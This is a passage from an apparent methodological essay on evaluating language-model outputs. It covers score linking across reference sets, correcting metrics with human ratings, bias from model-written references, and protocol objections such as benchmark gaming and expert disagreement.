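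A conversion also has to work for every group of test takers. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes measures of how much a conversion differs between groups. Researchers could do the same with anchor outputs, for example by calculating one conversion from systems that write short reports and another from systems that write long ones. If the two conversions clearly differ, neither is safe to use for all systems.

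The medical and radiology results show both outcomes. With the Qwen judge, subtracting 2.25 points from each system's original score on HealthBench Professional gives its score after splitting to within 0.7 points. The test favors this correction because the 2.25 comes from the same six systems, but the result suggests a simple link could work there. No single correction works for the X-ray rewrite that moved the scores of MedVersa and MedGemma-4B in opposite directions. Even the best one would be wrong by 0.10 for each of them.

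Linking can't resolve a reversed ranking either, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the systems in the same order. If Libra leads CheXOne under one set of references and trails it under another, no such conversion can make the two rankings match.

The anchors also have to resemble the systems researchers want to compare. Outputs from 2018 may show how scores against two sets of references differ for clumsy summaries, but that helps little in comparing the fluent summaries of current models.

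### Correcting automatic scores with human ratings

A link shows how one study's scores correspond to another's, but both studies could be biased. Human ratings of a small sample can correct that bias, at least as far as the raters themselves are reliable. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this approach prediction-powered evaluation. A metric scores both systems' outputs for every text, and people rate the outputs for a random sample of the texts. The corrected estimate of A's lead is

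λ × metric's lead on the unrated texts + (people's lead on the rated texts − λ × metric's lead on the rated texts)

where λ controls how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose people rate 100 of 1,000 texts. On those 100, A leads by 5 points on the metric but by only 2 in people's ratings. On the other 900, A leads by 4 on the metric. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 + (2 − 5) = 1, because the metric overstated A's lead by 3 points on the rated texts and the formula subtracts those 3 points from A's lead on the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 2 + (2 − 2.5) = 1.5, and with λ = 0 it is 2, the lead from people's ratings alone.

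The correction works because the rated texts are a random sample, so the metric's average lead should be the same on rated and unrated texts, apart from chance. The two terms with λ therefore cancel out on average and leave the lead that people would have given over all the texts. Even a biased metric doesn't bias the result, but this would no longer be guaranteed if the researchers chose the easiest texts for people to rate.

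A good metric makes the estimate more precise. When there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, the share of human ratings that a metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation, across texts, between A's lead according to people and A's lead according to the metric. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, so 64 rated texts give about the same precision as 100 would without the metric. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative.

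A metric that ranks systems well may therefore save fewer ratings than its rankings suggest. AutoNuggetizer's scores, for example, agreed with the assessors' much more closely over many questions (tau of 0.887) than on single questions (0.490). The saving depends on agreement about individual texts, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to it.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets and found that rating both systems on the same texts is generally more efficient than rating them on different ones. They also offer a version of the significance test for small samples, though it assumes that the differences between the systems are spread symmetrically around their average.

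This method could make studies with different judges comparable, because each estimates the lead that human raters would give. If two studies use the same texts, rater qualifications and guidelines, their estimates should differ only by chance. The method can't correct mistakes that the raters share, such as overlooking a wrong dose.

### Whether models can supply more references

Reporting scores on five sets of references is expensive if experts write them all. Language models could write additional references, which sometimes helps. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which model-written paraphrases or translations brought automatic scores closer to human judgments.

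Their own benchmark, which has 50 school-level questions in Khmer, shows the drawbacks. Nine models wrote its 18,274 references. Each model comes from a different family, meaning one developer's models and any that others have fine-tuned from them. An answer's score depends on required keywords and on how many short runs of characters it shares with the references.

The ranking of 19 models seemed very stable. Rankings based on 40 references per question had a rank correlation of between 0.95 and 1.00 with the ranking based on all the references, which averaged 365 per question. But when Loem and colleagues counted a model's own references in its score, the score rose by up to 0.04 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. This changed eight of the 19 ranks, mostly by moving models that had written references above models that hadn't.

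The advantage extended to other models in the same family. In one experiment, each question had 40 references, ten from each of four model families. Replacing one family's references with those of an outside family lowered the score of the model that wrote the originals by about 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing a different family's references changed that model's score by less than 0.01. Other models from the replaced family also scored lower, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

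When scoring a model, the benchmark's leaderboard leaves out references written by that model but keeps those written by others in its family. Given these results, leaving out the whole family's references would be safer. Machine-made translation references had a similar problem. GPT-5.5 ranked first by chrF against references it had partly written, but eighth in the human ratings.

Model-written references can also be wrong. In a separate test, Loem and colleagues filtered the references automatically, then a team member checked a sample. Only 52% of the references from Gemma-4-31B and 8% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B were valid. For Japanese, the figures were 75% and 50%, so a model that is adequate in one language may be unusable in another.

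A stable ranking doesn't show that the scores are right, either. A native speaker who had written the questions ranked answers from four leading models and two small ones. The benchmark's scores matched the speaker's ranking in 97.4% of comparisons between a leading model and a small one, but in only 59.8% of comparisons between two leading models, where guessing would match 50%.

Models also write more alike than people do. *References Matter* found that summaries by different models varied far less than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and sentence structure. Five model-written sets of references could therefore make a ranking look more stable than five human-written sets would. Mixing model families helps somewhat. When one family wrote all 40 references for each question, they contained 59% of the character runs in an outside family's answers. The share rose to 74%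 when eight families wrote the 40 references.

The safest use of models is probably to restate what an expert has already written, as Jeong and colleagues did with X-ray reports. The medical content still comes from a radiologist, though the new wording may raise scores for models from the same family as the one that rewrote it. Evaluators should use rewriting models from several families, have experts check a sample, and report results on the original references separately. If they need to know how experts differ about content, they still have to ask more experts.

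### Three objections

The protocol standardizes how studies document and calculate scores, but lets the definition of a good answer vary by task. A hospital can still require its own headings, and a benchmark for emergency advice can give a missed referral more weight than everything else combined. This avoids the worst effects of uniform rules, which some researchers will object suit no task well.

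The rule about single requirements is harder to defend for qualities that don't divide neatly, such as whether a story is moving or a report is good enough to publish. For these, a criterion can ask for one overall judgment and describe what each score means. Aich and colleagues don't count a criterion with such descriptions as bundled. The protocol could also let researchers use a single set of references, as long as they state that they haven't measured how much the results depend on who wrote it. Without this exception, small teams and fields with few experts might be unable to follow the protocol.

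Another objection is that public criteria invite gaming, which is a real risk. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with access to the nuggets for 19 report requests, and its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%.

However, the protocol lets evaluators keep the references and item-specific criteria secret until they retire that version of the test, while publishing the rest from the start. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run evaluations without revealing the test material to participants. Evaluators could also publish a hash of the secret files, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed them.

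Outsiders can't check reference answers for errors if the answers are kept secret. Researchers have found many errors in published references, so the evaluators should have independent experts inspect the secret ones before the test begins.

The last objection is that experts disagree even when they use the same rubric. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they judged. The radiologists who checked Jeong and colleagues' rewritten reports had a detailed guide and only three options, yet they were unanimous on whether two reports were clinically equivalent for just 68.5% of the pairs. They were unanimous on whether a report was realistic 59.1% of the time. Better instructions might raise these figures, but complete agreement is unrealistic.

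Disagreement among experts is a reason to publish each expert's verdicts, not only the consensus. A study can then score the systems separately under each expert, as the team in the example did with each journalist. If A leads under every expert, their disagreements don't affect that comparison. If the lead changes, readers should know that the result depends on the choice of expert. The experts have to judge at least some of the same answers, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a strict expert or a hard set of questions.
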